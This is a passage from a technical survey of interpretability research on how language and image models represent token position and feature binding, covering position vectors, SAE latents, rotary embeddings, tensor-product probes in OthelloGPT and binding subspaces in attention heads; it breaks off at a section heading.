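Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to four language models widely used in 2023. The table gives averages across layers on ordinary web text. The rank estimates how many dimensions the position vectors need, and the relative size compares them with the activations after subtracting the global mean.

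| Model | How it receives position | Rank of position vectors | Relative size | Cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned absolute vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned absolute vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | Distance penalty in attention | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary embeddings | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In all four models, the position vectors occupy about a dozen dimensions or fewer, out of hundreds or thousands. They often trace a smooth spiral, in which neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarity between position vectors changes smoothly enough from one position to the next, a few low-frequency waves can approximate that similarity, which would account for the low rank. The structure barely depends on meaning, since the rank was again about 10 when Song and Zhong gave BLOOM sequences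 of random tokens.

Position and context are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2 and BERT. This is only weak evidence that the two add without interfering, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The two models that don't add position vectors have a much smaller position component, and it overlaps more with context. On encyclopedia text, the cosine between position and context reached 0.32 in Llama 2. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that the position embeddings cause these differences.

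The average also helps explain why attention heads often attend to nearby tokens. Song and Zhong calculated the scores that GPT-2's position vectors would produce without any content. In more than 43% of heads, at least 80% of positions scored highest with themselves among the positions they could attend to. The vectors change smoothly from one position to the next, so neighbouring positions score highly too.

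### Latents that track position in text

Averaging activations at each position can only find location counted from the start of the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* looked for other kinds of location in Gemma 2 2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. For each dense (frequently active) latent, the researchers measured how far each activation pointed along the latent's atom in 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They then calculated its rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, from the last line break and from the start of the passage. A latent counted as a position latent if at least one of these correlations was above 0.4 in absolute value.

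Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that track position within the whole passage appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent in layer 5 responded at the beginnings of real paragraphs but not after line breaks that the researchers had inserted for formatting, so it seems to follow the structure of the text more closely than the line-break count used to find it does. These correlations don't test for order of mention, which can serve as an entity's address.

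Gemma 2 uses rotary embeddings, so it has no position vector at the input for the SAE to recover. It must build the signals in its residual stream from other cues, most obviously full stops and line breaks. Another cue is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes the start of a text look different from the end.

The evidence that these latents represent position comes from correlations rather than ablations. Full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, so the sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart. The sparsity penalty does little to align each dense atom with a single feature, because latents that are nearly always active incur about the same penalty however they split the features between them. The "sentence" and "paragraph" latents could therefore both be mixtures of the model's own signals, and the same ambiguity applies to low-rank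 factors.

Many of the dense latents form pairs whose atoms are nearly opposite, so the two latents cover the positive and negative halves of one direction. Either latent alone would show only one end of a quantity such as distance from the start of a sentence, so the two are best studied together.

### Networks with a separate channel for position

If an architecture gives position its own channel, finding position should not require a dictionary. Two studies from 2026 tested how well such a channel keeps position out of everything else.

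One common design with a separate channel is multi-head latent attention, which the company DeepSeek introduced in its language model DeepSeek-V2 to save memory. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes. This design compresses each activation $h$ into a short vector $c$ and stores that instead:

$$c = \mathrm{norm}(W_D h), \qquad k = \big[\,W_K c\;;\;\mathrm{RoPE}(W_R h)\,\big], \qquad v = W_V c$$

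The key $k$ has two parts. One comes from the compressed vector and has no rotation, and the other comes directly from $h$ and carries the rotary position signal. The value $v$ comes only from the compressed vector.

*Through the Bottleneck*, from July 2026, tested how much position still gets into the compressed vector in a model with 24 layers and 114 million parameters. Its activations have 512 dimensions and its compressed vectors have 128. The researchers trained linear probes on 12,800 tokens from simple children's stories. These are the results at layer 12:

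| Property | From the compressed vector | From the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| The next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The paper's conclusion that the model has learned to discard position from the compressed vector is too strong. The probe was more than three times as accurate as guessing among 16 bins, which would be right 6.25% of the time, and a non-linear probe might find more. The compressed vector also kept more of the residual stream's accuracy on position (58%) than on the next token (49%), so compression did not affect position disproportionately.

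Lack of room doesn't seem to explain the loss. On average, 59 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 99% of the sum of the compression matrix's squared singular values, so the model could probably have stored more about position than it did. The results come from a single training run, without an ordinary model of the same size for comparison.

A more thorough separation keeps position apart through the whole network. STELLAR computes its location factor only at the end, but Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, gave each token two activations from the start, one of 48 dimensions for absolute position and one of 720 for meaning. Apart from special rules for the markers at the start and end of a text, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ adds three terms:

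$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\text{sem}}\cdot k_j^{\text{sem}}}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_i^{\text{pos}}\cdot k_j^{\text{pos}}}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{i-j}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the queries and keys, and $b_{i-j}$ is a learned number that depends on the distance between the tokens. The formula omits the two terms that combine content with position when a model uses ordinary absolute embeddings. The head applies the resulting weights to each stream separately. The streams mix only in the feed-forward step after attention, which reads both and writes a separate update to each.

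Lequeu and colleagues trained the six-layer model to fill in missing words, using only the semantic stream to make the predictions. They started each text at a random position number so that opening words would not always get the same position vectors.

Two dimensions captured 94.1% of the variance in the learned position vectors, against 23.4% for those of a comparable model with ordinary absolute embeddings. In the deeper layers, the position stream held more than a running count. Tokens of the same sentence moved close together, and the clusters for different sentences moved apart. Splitting the feed-forward step in two, so that it processed position and content separately, prevented this structure from developing. The position stream apparently needs information from the content stream to represent where sentences end.

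Lequeu and colleagues then used linear probes to predict a token's position both in a 512-token document and in its own sentence. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in position that the probe can predict, where 1 is perfect.

| Model or stream | Document position, first layer | Document position, fifth layer | Document position, last layer | Place in sentence, fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
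| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Learned distance terms only | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Absolute | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Separate streams: position | 0.99 | 0.89 | – | 0.06 |
| Separate streams: semantic | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

A linear probe can barely read a token's place in the document from the rotary model. The absolute model represents it almost perfectly at first but loses most of it in the last layer. (The paper's text gives 0.34 for that layer, not 0.24, but both values show a large loss.) The researchers suspected that the model discards position to make room for its prediction. They trained another two-stream model in which both streams feed the prediction, and its position stream also lost information in the last layer. The main version doesn't use the position stream after the last layer, so a value for it there wouldn't be meaningful.

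The architecture was built to separate meaning from location, but its semantic stream still contains some document position and all of the readable information about a token's place in its sentence. A likely source of this remaining position information is the distance term $b_{i-j}$, which mainly supported heads that match tokens by meaning. Lequeu and colleagues removed each of the three terms in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Of the 36 heads, nine specialised in meaning, and absolute position strongly affected the other 27. No head relied mainly on the distance term.

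The separation only slightly reduced performance on standard tests. On the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, the two-stream model scored 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the absolute and rotary models. On a suite of probes for 65 linguistic properties, it scored best or tied for best on 42. It has about 6% more parameters than the main comparison models, but it also beat a rotary model of matching size in four of the suite's five areas. The study doesn't cover large models or models that generate text.

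### Rows and columns in image models

In October 2026, Mannes and colleagues published a direct comparison of absolute and rotary embeddings in image transformers. They used four existing models of each kind and one hybrid with both. Each model divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches.

The researchers shuffled the patches' contents but left the position signals in place, so that clues in the pictures could not reveal a patch's square. Any probe that could still predict the square had to be using the position signal.

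For the absolute models, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream entering the third of twelve layers. For each of the 196 squares, they picked the latent most specific to its row and the one most specific to its column. Many squares shared latents, so they selected only 20 of the 3,840 latents in the main model and between 18 and 24 in the others. The row and column bands of 18 of the main model's 20 latents tiled the grid in order.

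Zeroing these 20 latents cut the probe's accuracy at predicting the exact square to 22.9%, whereas zeroing 20 random latents left it at 99.1%. Random latents are a poor comparison, though, because the median latent is active on fewer than 0.5% of patches, while the position latents are active on 14 to 31%. Mannes and colleagues therefore also zeroed latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the position latents, and the probe's accuracy still barely fell.

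These tests share a weakness. Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction throws away the reconstruction error, which might contain position too. When the researchers added the error back, so that only the contribution of the position latents was missing, much of the probe's accuracy returned. These figures come from a separate run on 1,000 images:

| Absolute model | Reconstruction, unedited | Position latents zeroed | Position latents zeroed, error restored |
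|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (main model) | 100.0% | 16.6% | 67.2% |
| DINO | 96.8% | 5.9% | 84.4% |
| AugReg | 99.9% | 28.4% | 93.2% |
| SAM | 100.0% | 8.8% | 57.0% |

The SAE found a readable map of the grid, but not everything the network stores about position. Deleting the 20 latents would therefore still leave the network with some information about where its patches are.

The position information in the error has a different form. In the intact models, patches that are close on the grid tend to have similar activations, with a rank correlation between closeness and similarity of 0.47 to 0.76. With the position latents zeroed and the error restored, the correlation was 0.07 to 0.25. A probe can learn an arbitrary label for each of the 196 grid positions, so it doesn't need neighbouring patches to have similar activations.

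The network seems to need position information. Shuffling the main model's position vectors among the squares reduced classification accuracy from 81.2% to 28.5%. The probe's accuracy stayed at 100% because every square still had its own vector.

To test whether the network uses the position latents themselves, Mannes and colleagues swapped their values between patches and restored the error each time. One swap took the values from the same square of a different image, which changes the image they come from but not the location they indicate. Another took them from a different square of the same image. One of the four models, DINO, has no classifier, which leaves three to compare:

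| Edit to the position latents | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Swapped with the same square of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Swapped with another square of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Zeroed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Matched non-position latents zeroed instead | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

Swapping these latents between images did almost no harm, which is good evidence that they carry location and very little content. The classifier depends on the location they indicate, as shown by the damage when they were swapped within an image. Changing location also affected how the network classified content. In one picture, the swap changed the classification from coffee pot to water jug, although no pixel had changed. That makes sense if recognising an object depends on how its parts are arranged. A network can represent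 content and location separately and still combine them to recognise an object.

Row and column information could also be removed separately. Zeroing only the row latents of the main model reduced the $R^2$ of a probe for the row from 0.99 to about 0.51 and left the probe for the column unaffected. Zeroing the column latents had the opposite effect. In all four models, later layers did not recover the lost position, because an absolute model receives its position signal only once.

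### Editing the rotations instead

The same approach failed on the rotary models. In one of them, passing the activations through an SAE without any edit changed the grid correlation by up to 0.21, compared with about 0.06 in two absolute models, so the reconstruction itself distorted what the researchers wanted to measure. In DINOv3, zeroing the 22 most position-specific latents lowered the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.86. No latent in either rotary model was nearly as specific to a row or column as those in the absolute models.

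The rotations are easier to edit because setting a plane's angle to zero removes its position signal exactly, with no dictionary or reconstruction error. The edit can target rows or columns alone, in any choice of layers and heads. With all rotations off, the row and column probes fell to chance in every rotary model. In the main rotary model, switching off only the row planes reduced row accuracy from 65.5% to 7.8%, where chance is 7.1%, and left column accuracy at about 63%. The separation was less clean in DINOv3, where the same edit also lowered column accuracy by seven points.

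A probe can recover a patch's absolute row even though rotations convey only the offset between two patches. The edge of the image appears to provide the reference point, since a patch there has neighbours on one side only. At the input to the fifth layer, the probes were right for 95 to 100% of patches on an edge and 14 to 56% of those in the centre.

Rotary models can also rebuild position after losing it. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and kept them on in the later ones. By the last layer, the grid correlation had recovered 50 to 71% of the gap between its value without any rotations and its normal value. Particular heads did much of the rebuilding, and most of those restored mainly rows or mainly columns. In each of the three rotary models with a classifier, removing the head that rebuilt the most position lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points,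 more than removing any other head.

An experimenter can therefore remove location from a model with absolute position embeddings by editing the residual stream once, in an early layer. In a rotary model, later layers would restore much of that information, so the experimenter has to change the rotations in every layer where they matter. This rule comes from image models and should be applied to text with care. Gemma 2 is also rotary, but SAEs trained on it have latents that track position. A model can build such signals from punctuation and the fixed reading direction of text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also required a correlation of 0.4, which is a looser standard than a clean band of image rows.

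In the hybrid model, probe accuracy alone can mislead about whether the rotations matter. With the rotations turned off, a probe in the fifth layer identified the exact square of 88.6% of patches, slightly more than the 85.1% in the intact model, but classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The added vectors were enough to make position readable in the early layers, though accurate classification still depended on the rotations.

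Only one absolute model and one rotary model in the study share a training recipe. Those two reach the same accuracy but still differ as expected. Grid structure is present at the input in the absolute model, while the rotary model builds it up over several layers. All the models are small or mid-sized and work at the same low resolution. The researchers edited latents in the absolute models and rotations in the rotary ones, so effect sizes aren't comparable between the two groups.

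### Local and global latents in CLIP

A latent can also depend on location indirectly, through how much of the image it uses. A "dog" latent might respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole animal. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this extent the latent's information scope. They studied it in CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, using BatchTopK SAEs on the final layer.

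Their test compares two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch diagonally. In the region that the crops share, the pixels of each patch are identical, but the patch has a different place in the grid and slightly different surroundings. For latent $j$, the researchers take the five images that activate it most and record its map of activity over the shared region in both crops. They scale each map to a total of 1 and calculate the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance that activity has to move to turn one map into the other. The contextual dependency score is

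$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

where $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$ are the two maps for image $m$ and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared region. A latent that responds to fur stays on the fur and scores close to zero. A latent whose activity jumps to a distant patch scores high.

Most latents had low scores, with separate peaks at higher scores, so Ro and colleagues set each model's threshold between the two. In the smallest model, this gave 17,329 local latents and 7,247 global ones. The global latents were active mainly on outlier patches, the few patches, often in plain background, whose activation vectors are unusually long. Earlier research had found that these patches hold information about the whole image. A shift of one patch could completely change which patches became outliers.

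Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch activations and trained linear probes on what remained. The probes classified images, labelled regions (scored by overlap with the correct regions) and estimated depth (scored by error).

| Model | Latents removed | Classification | Region labelling | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
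| | Global | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | Local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | None | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | Global | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | Local | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| | Global | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| | Local | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing the local latents roughly halved the region-labelling score in the two smaller models and lowered it by more than a third in the largest, so tasks that need a separate answer for each patch depend on these latents. Part of the effect may come from their number, since they outnumber the global latents by more than two to one in every model. For classification, the pattern does not hold in the high-resolution model, where removing either group improved the result. The global latents alone seem to be enough for a linear classifier in that model.

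The information scope score doesn't identify latents that represent location. Suppose a latent responds to everything in the third row of the grid. When the crop shifts by one patch, the latent's activity moves by one patch relative to the picture. The smallest CLIP model has a grid of 14 by 14 patches, so the shared region is 13 patches wide and the latent's score is $1/(13\sqrt2)$, or about 0.05. This is below the model's threshold of 0.14, so the row latent would be classed as local, along with latents for fur and stripes. Shuffling the patches, as Mannes and colleagues did, would distinguish the row latent from a fur latent, because the fur latent's activity would follow the fur while the row latent's activity would stay in the third row.

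## Which property belongs to which object

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A method could find every colour and shape in a network's activations and still not reveal which picture the network had received, because it would miss the binding, which is the information about which colour belongs to which shape. Networks can store the binding by combining properties into pairs, but they often seem to rely on location instead.

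### Two scenes with the same sum

Suppose that a single activation has to represent the whole picture. If the network adds one vector for each property, both pictures give

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

and no later computation can recover which shape was red.

The network could instead multiply each shape by its colour before adding. Let square and red each be $(1,0)$ in their own spaces, and let circle and blue each be $(0,1)$. The outer product of square and red is then a table with a 1 in the square row and the red column. Adding the table for the other object gives

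$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{red square, blue circle}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{blue square, red circle}}$$

Multiplying a table from the left by the square vector gives the table's first row, which is the colour of the square. This is $(1,0)$, or red, for the first picture and $(0,1)$, or blue, for the second.

Paul Smolensky proposed this scheme in 1990 as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures. A structure has roles, such as the squares of a board, and fillers that occupy them, such as the pieces. If role $i$ has the vector $r_i$ and its filler has the vector $f_{y(i)}$, the tensor product representation of the structure is

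$$B = \sum_i r_i\, f_{y(i)}^\top$$

In the two pictures, the shapes are the roles and the colours are the fillers.

The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If circle were $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading the first picture with the square vector would give red plus 0.6 times blue. Reading it with $(1, -0.75)$ would give exactly red, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with square and 0 with circle. An exact readout like this exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. If there are more roles than dimensions, the vectors can't be linearly independent, so some interference is unavoidable, as in superposition.

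A table of shapes and colours still doesn't represent identity. Two identical red squares would put a 2 in one entry, and so would a single red square at twice the strength. Telling the two squares apart requires another factor, such as location.

Recurrent networks can learn a similar representation without being designed to. In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* that sums of filler-role products could reconstruct these networks' activations.

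### When a dictionary loses the pairing

If an SAE has separate latents for colours and shapes and receives one activation for the whole picture, it gives both pictures the same code. If the network distinguishes the pictures, the difference ends up in the reconstruction error. A joint atom for "red square" would preserve the pairing. Joint atoms make it harder to separate content from location, but in a single activation they are the simplest way for a sum of atoms to record which colour goes with which shape.

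Applying the SAE patch by patch often avoids the problem. Patches in the square activate latents for red and square, patches in the circle activate latents for blue and circle, and the patch numbers show which properties belong together. This works as long as each patch's activation describes only one object. It can fail when two objects share a patch, or in later layers, where attention has mixed in information from elsewhere in the picture. It also fails if a researcher pools the latents from all patches into one list.

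Large objects cause a different difficulty. A patch in the middle of a large red square shows red but no corners, so the latents for red and square may be active on different patches. The code then records both properties and their locations, but not that the patches belong to the same object.

### Tensor products in a board game

Researchers know the roles and fillers in a board game in advance. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello. The model receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next, but earlier researchers had found that its activations also represent the board. A linear probe for each square reads one activation of 512 numbers and classifies the square as empty, occupied by the player to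 move or occupied by the opponent, with 99% accuracy.

These probes amount to 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Nothing in them connects "opponent's piece on D3" with "opponent's piece on D4", or with "empty square on D3". The new probe builds in both connections. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each of the three states (which the researchers call colours), and a linear map $M$ that turns the activation $h$ into a binding matrix. Its score for colour $c$ on square $s$ is

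$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top\, M(h)\, f_c$$

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, this probe also reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

Some of that saving does not depend on the model, because predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between a square's three scores. Two directions per square are therefore enough, or 128 in all. The binding matrix has $52 \times 2 = 104$ entries, a modest compression of 128. Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with SVD. At the same number of parameters, the SVD version reached only 85% accuracy, and needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This suggests that the shared vectors capture more structure than low rank alone. However, the comparison favours the tensor-product probe, because it was trained to predict the board, while SVD minimises the error in the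 linear probes' directions.

Multiplying the learned square and colour vectors and mapping the product back into activation space nearly reproduces the independently trained linear probes, so the probes' separate directions share a common geometry. One axis of the colour vectors distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones, and the other distinguishes the two players. The arrangement of the square vectors resembles the board, with about 60% of their nearest neighbours belonging to adjacent squares. Distances in rows and columns explain 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% for a probe trained on random codes of the same boards. The rules of the game and the design of the probe therefore account for part of the geometry but not all of it.

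To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers changed the colour of a square in the activations. They added

$$r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$$

to the binding matrix, converted the change back into activation space, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were the legal ones for the edited board. On 1,000 test boards the average number of errors was close to zero, even after several edits at once. They searched over edit strengths for each board, which makes the test fairly lenient.

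Edits with the ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The interventions therefore show that the directions affect the model's moves, but not that the model builds them from shared square and colour vectors. Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that the factors aren't unique, because $M$ can compensate for a change in the square or colour vectors. The method is also limited because the researchers had to know which roles and fillers to look for. They suggest that some SAE latents may also be products of simpler parts. If so, describing each latent separately would miss what the latents share.

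### Singular vectors inside attention

A language model has no board, but it has to solve a similar problem when it reads:

"The apple is in box O. The jam is in box Z. The pen is in box B. Which box is the jam in?"

The model could retrieve the answer by order, identifying the jam as part of the second pair and then fetching the second box. It could also retrieve it by word, selecting the box whose activation contains "jam". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, 2025) found that models use both methods, along with a "reflexive" method in which an earlier step has already found the answer and the model selects the box that matches it.

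Attention heads carry out much of this matching. With query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, a head's score between activations $x_t$ and $x_s$ is, leaving out a constant, $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$. SVD breaks the combined matrix into separate matches:

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x_t\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot x_s)$$

Each term is large when the first activation points along $u_i$ and the second along $v_i$. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick applied SVD to attention weights and looked for singular vectors that align across heads, as they would if one head wrote information for another to read.

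SVD of the weights orders these terms by strength, without indicating which property each one matches. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a named property instead. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts, average the product $qk^\top$ over pairs in which the property matches, and subtract the average over pairs in which it does not:

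$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose that queries and keys have just two coordinates, one for order and one for word, each equal to $1$ or $-1$ at random. If the orders match, the average product of the order coordinates is 1. If they differ, it is $-1$. All the other products average zero in both cases, so

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

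The result has rank one and points along the order coordinate. In a real head, the SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the query and key subspaces where the match takes place, and the number of large singular values gives their dimension.

The researchers first checked the method on small attention heads that they had trained to match two known variables. The method recovered the correct dimensions when the head had room for both variables. When the head did not have room, it stored them in superposition, and the recovered dimensions were wrong.

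### Order and word subspaces in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B, using 3,000 prompts with nine objects in nine boxes. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they asked about the same object every time and shuffled its place in the list. To isolate words, they paired each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head, and words took up nine or ten.

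In the intervention, the researchers took the keys for the correct box and a randomly chosen wrong one and swapped their coordinates within the order subspace, the word subspace or both, leaving the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping in either subspace alone moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping in both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The results were similar in Qwen3-4B.

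This is good evidence that the two routes use different parts of the same heads. But the separation may not be complete. In an ordinary prompt, the correct box matches the question in both order and word, so each contrast could pick up some of the other property. When the subspaces overlap, the share of a head's score that belongs to each depends on which one the researchers remove first. In one example, part of the score belonged to neither subspace. The intervention also measures where a head attends, not whether the model changes its answer.

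### Addresses that transfer between texts

To test the answer itself, Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, looked at the activation of the last token after a question. Given a list of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", the hypothesis is that this activation is roughly

$$h = c_C + a_p$$

where $c_C$ depends on the text and $a_p$ is an address for the $p$-th fact, the same in every text. Switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should then always add $a_2 - a_1$, whatever the names and foods. Zhou estimated such differences by averaging over some texts and added them to the activation in new texts with four facts each. The question stayed the same, so an answer about the other fact would show that the address had transferred.

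A second test replaced the whole activation with one from a different text, in which the question asked about a fact in a different place. If the activation carries an address, the model should answer with the fact at the same place in its own text, but if it carries the content, the model should give the answer from the other text.

| Answers with the fact at the new address | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
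|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference added | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Difference from the same text added (upper limit) | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Whole activation copied from another text | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Copied activation, but with the question about the original place | 1.7% | 13.9% | 6.1% |

Random directions of the same length produced the target answer in at most 0.01% of cases. In these middle layers, copying the whole activation rarely gave the complete answer from the other text. The address is therefore separate to a considerable degree from the content it points to, since an experimenter can change the address and let the text supply the content.

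The address is a position in the order of facts, not of names or tokens. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, the activation was closer to the average activation for the second fact than to that for the third in 96 to 99% of cases. Tests with filler text, which changes the distance in tokens but not the order, supported the same conclusion, clearly in Qwen and less clearly in the other two models.

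Zhou's conclusion that models represent the fact in question by its order and not by the name is too strong as a general account of retrieval. A model must use Bob's name to determine that his fact is the second one, and the activation does carry the name in earlier layers. The average address also explains only 29% of the relevant variation in Gemma. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, adding the average difference worked in 44.5% of cases in Qwen but only 14.0% in Llama, where Lee and colleagues also found a sizeable word subspace.

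The order route also weakens in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that it becomes noisy in the middle, where the word and reflexive routes take over. Zhou offers a geometric explanation. In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses form a chain in which later neighbours are closer together, so a small error there is more likely to lead to the wrong fact. After allowing for differences between the models, the distance from an address to its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how well the edits reached it. In Qwen, edits reached the first fact in 82 to 95% of cases. The rate fell towards the middle of the list and usually rose slightly at the last fact.

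An order address connects Bob with his pear, as an identity would, but it is a kind of location, like the order direction that *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* found for entities. An SAE latent that responded to "the second fact" would help the model bind properties without representing anything about Bob.

### What counts as binding information

Images make it harder to tell whether a network represents binding at all, because a probe can often guess which objects are present from the colours and shapes alone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, published in June, give a definition that allows for this. They describe a scene with two lists. $F$ records which features are present, and $O$ records which objects are present, where each object is a combination of features. If $Z$ is the network's representation, its binding information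 is the mutual information between $O$ and $Z$:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at the representation, in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A stricter version subtracts the information about features:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction is valid because anyone who knows the objects also knows the features.

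If the two pictures from the start of the section are equally likely, $H(O)$ is 1 bit. Both pictures have the same features, so $F$ does not distinguish them. A sum of feature vectors contains 0 bits of binding information, and the tensor product contains 1. If each picture instead shows a single object, equally likely to be a red square, a red circle, a blue square or a blue circle, the plain sum contains 2 bits about the objects. All of them come from the features, so the stricter measure is zero. A probe's success at naming the object in single-object pictures is therefore not evidence of binding.

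The researchers estimate these quantities by training probes to predict whether each possible object is present. Each probe also receives the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed list, so the probes' losses add up to an estimate of $H(O \mid Z)$. A weak probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty and so underestimates the binding information.

The researchers tested DINOv2-Large on pictures of 18 non-overlapping coloured objects. Each picture used six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes, so most features appeared in several objects. They compared the patch activations with the network's summary vector, a single extra activation that represents the whole image. Each percentage is the share of the total uncertainty that a probe resolved.

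| Representation | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary vector | Four-layer network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The patches contain nearly all of the binding information and the summary vector contains about half, assuming the four-layer probe found most of what was there. The patch probe learns how much weight to give each patch, and when the target object was present, it almost always gave the most weight to a patch on that object. So it works much like a dictionary applied patch by patch, separating the objects by location. These pictures suit that approach because the objects never overlap.

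The summary vector has to bind properties without that help. The linear probe recovered very little information about the pairings, while a quadratic probe, which multiplies parts of the activation together, recovered about three times as much. If the vector stored its pairings as a plain table, as in the two-by-two example, a linear probe could read each entry, as linear probes can read the board from OthelloGPT. Huang and colleagues also built a quadratic probe from one shared matrix for each colour and one for each shape. It recovered only 2.4 bits less than the unrestricted quadratic probe, so the information still has a simple structure in terms of colours and shapes.

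A ReLU latent in an SAE is a linear score with a threshold, so a latent for "red square" on the summary vector would probably be about as unreliable as the linear probe. The 0.8% in the table exaggerates the point, however, because it is what remains after subtracting the information about features that a quadratic probe found. Subtracting what a linear probe found would leave 3.1 bits, or about 9%.

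Binding was harder when objects hid more of each other. In computer-generated scenes, lowering the camera to increase this overlap reduced the share of binding information beyond features from 58.7% to 45.0%. The probe in that test used the summary vector combined with the average of the patches, so it couldn't select the patches of one object.

### Do image models know which patches belong together?

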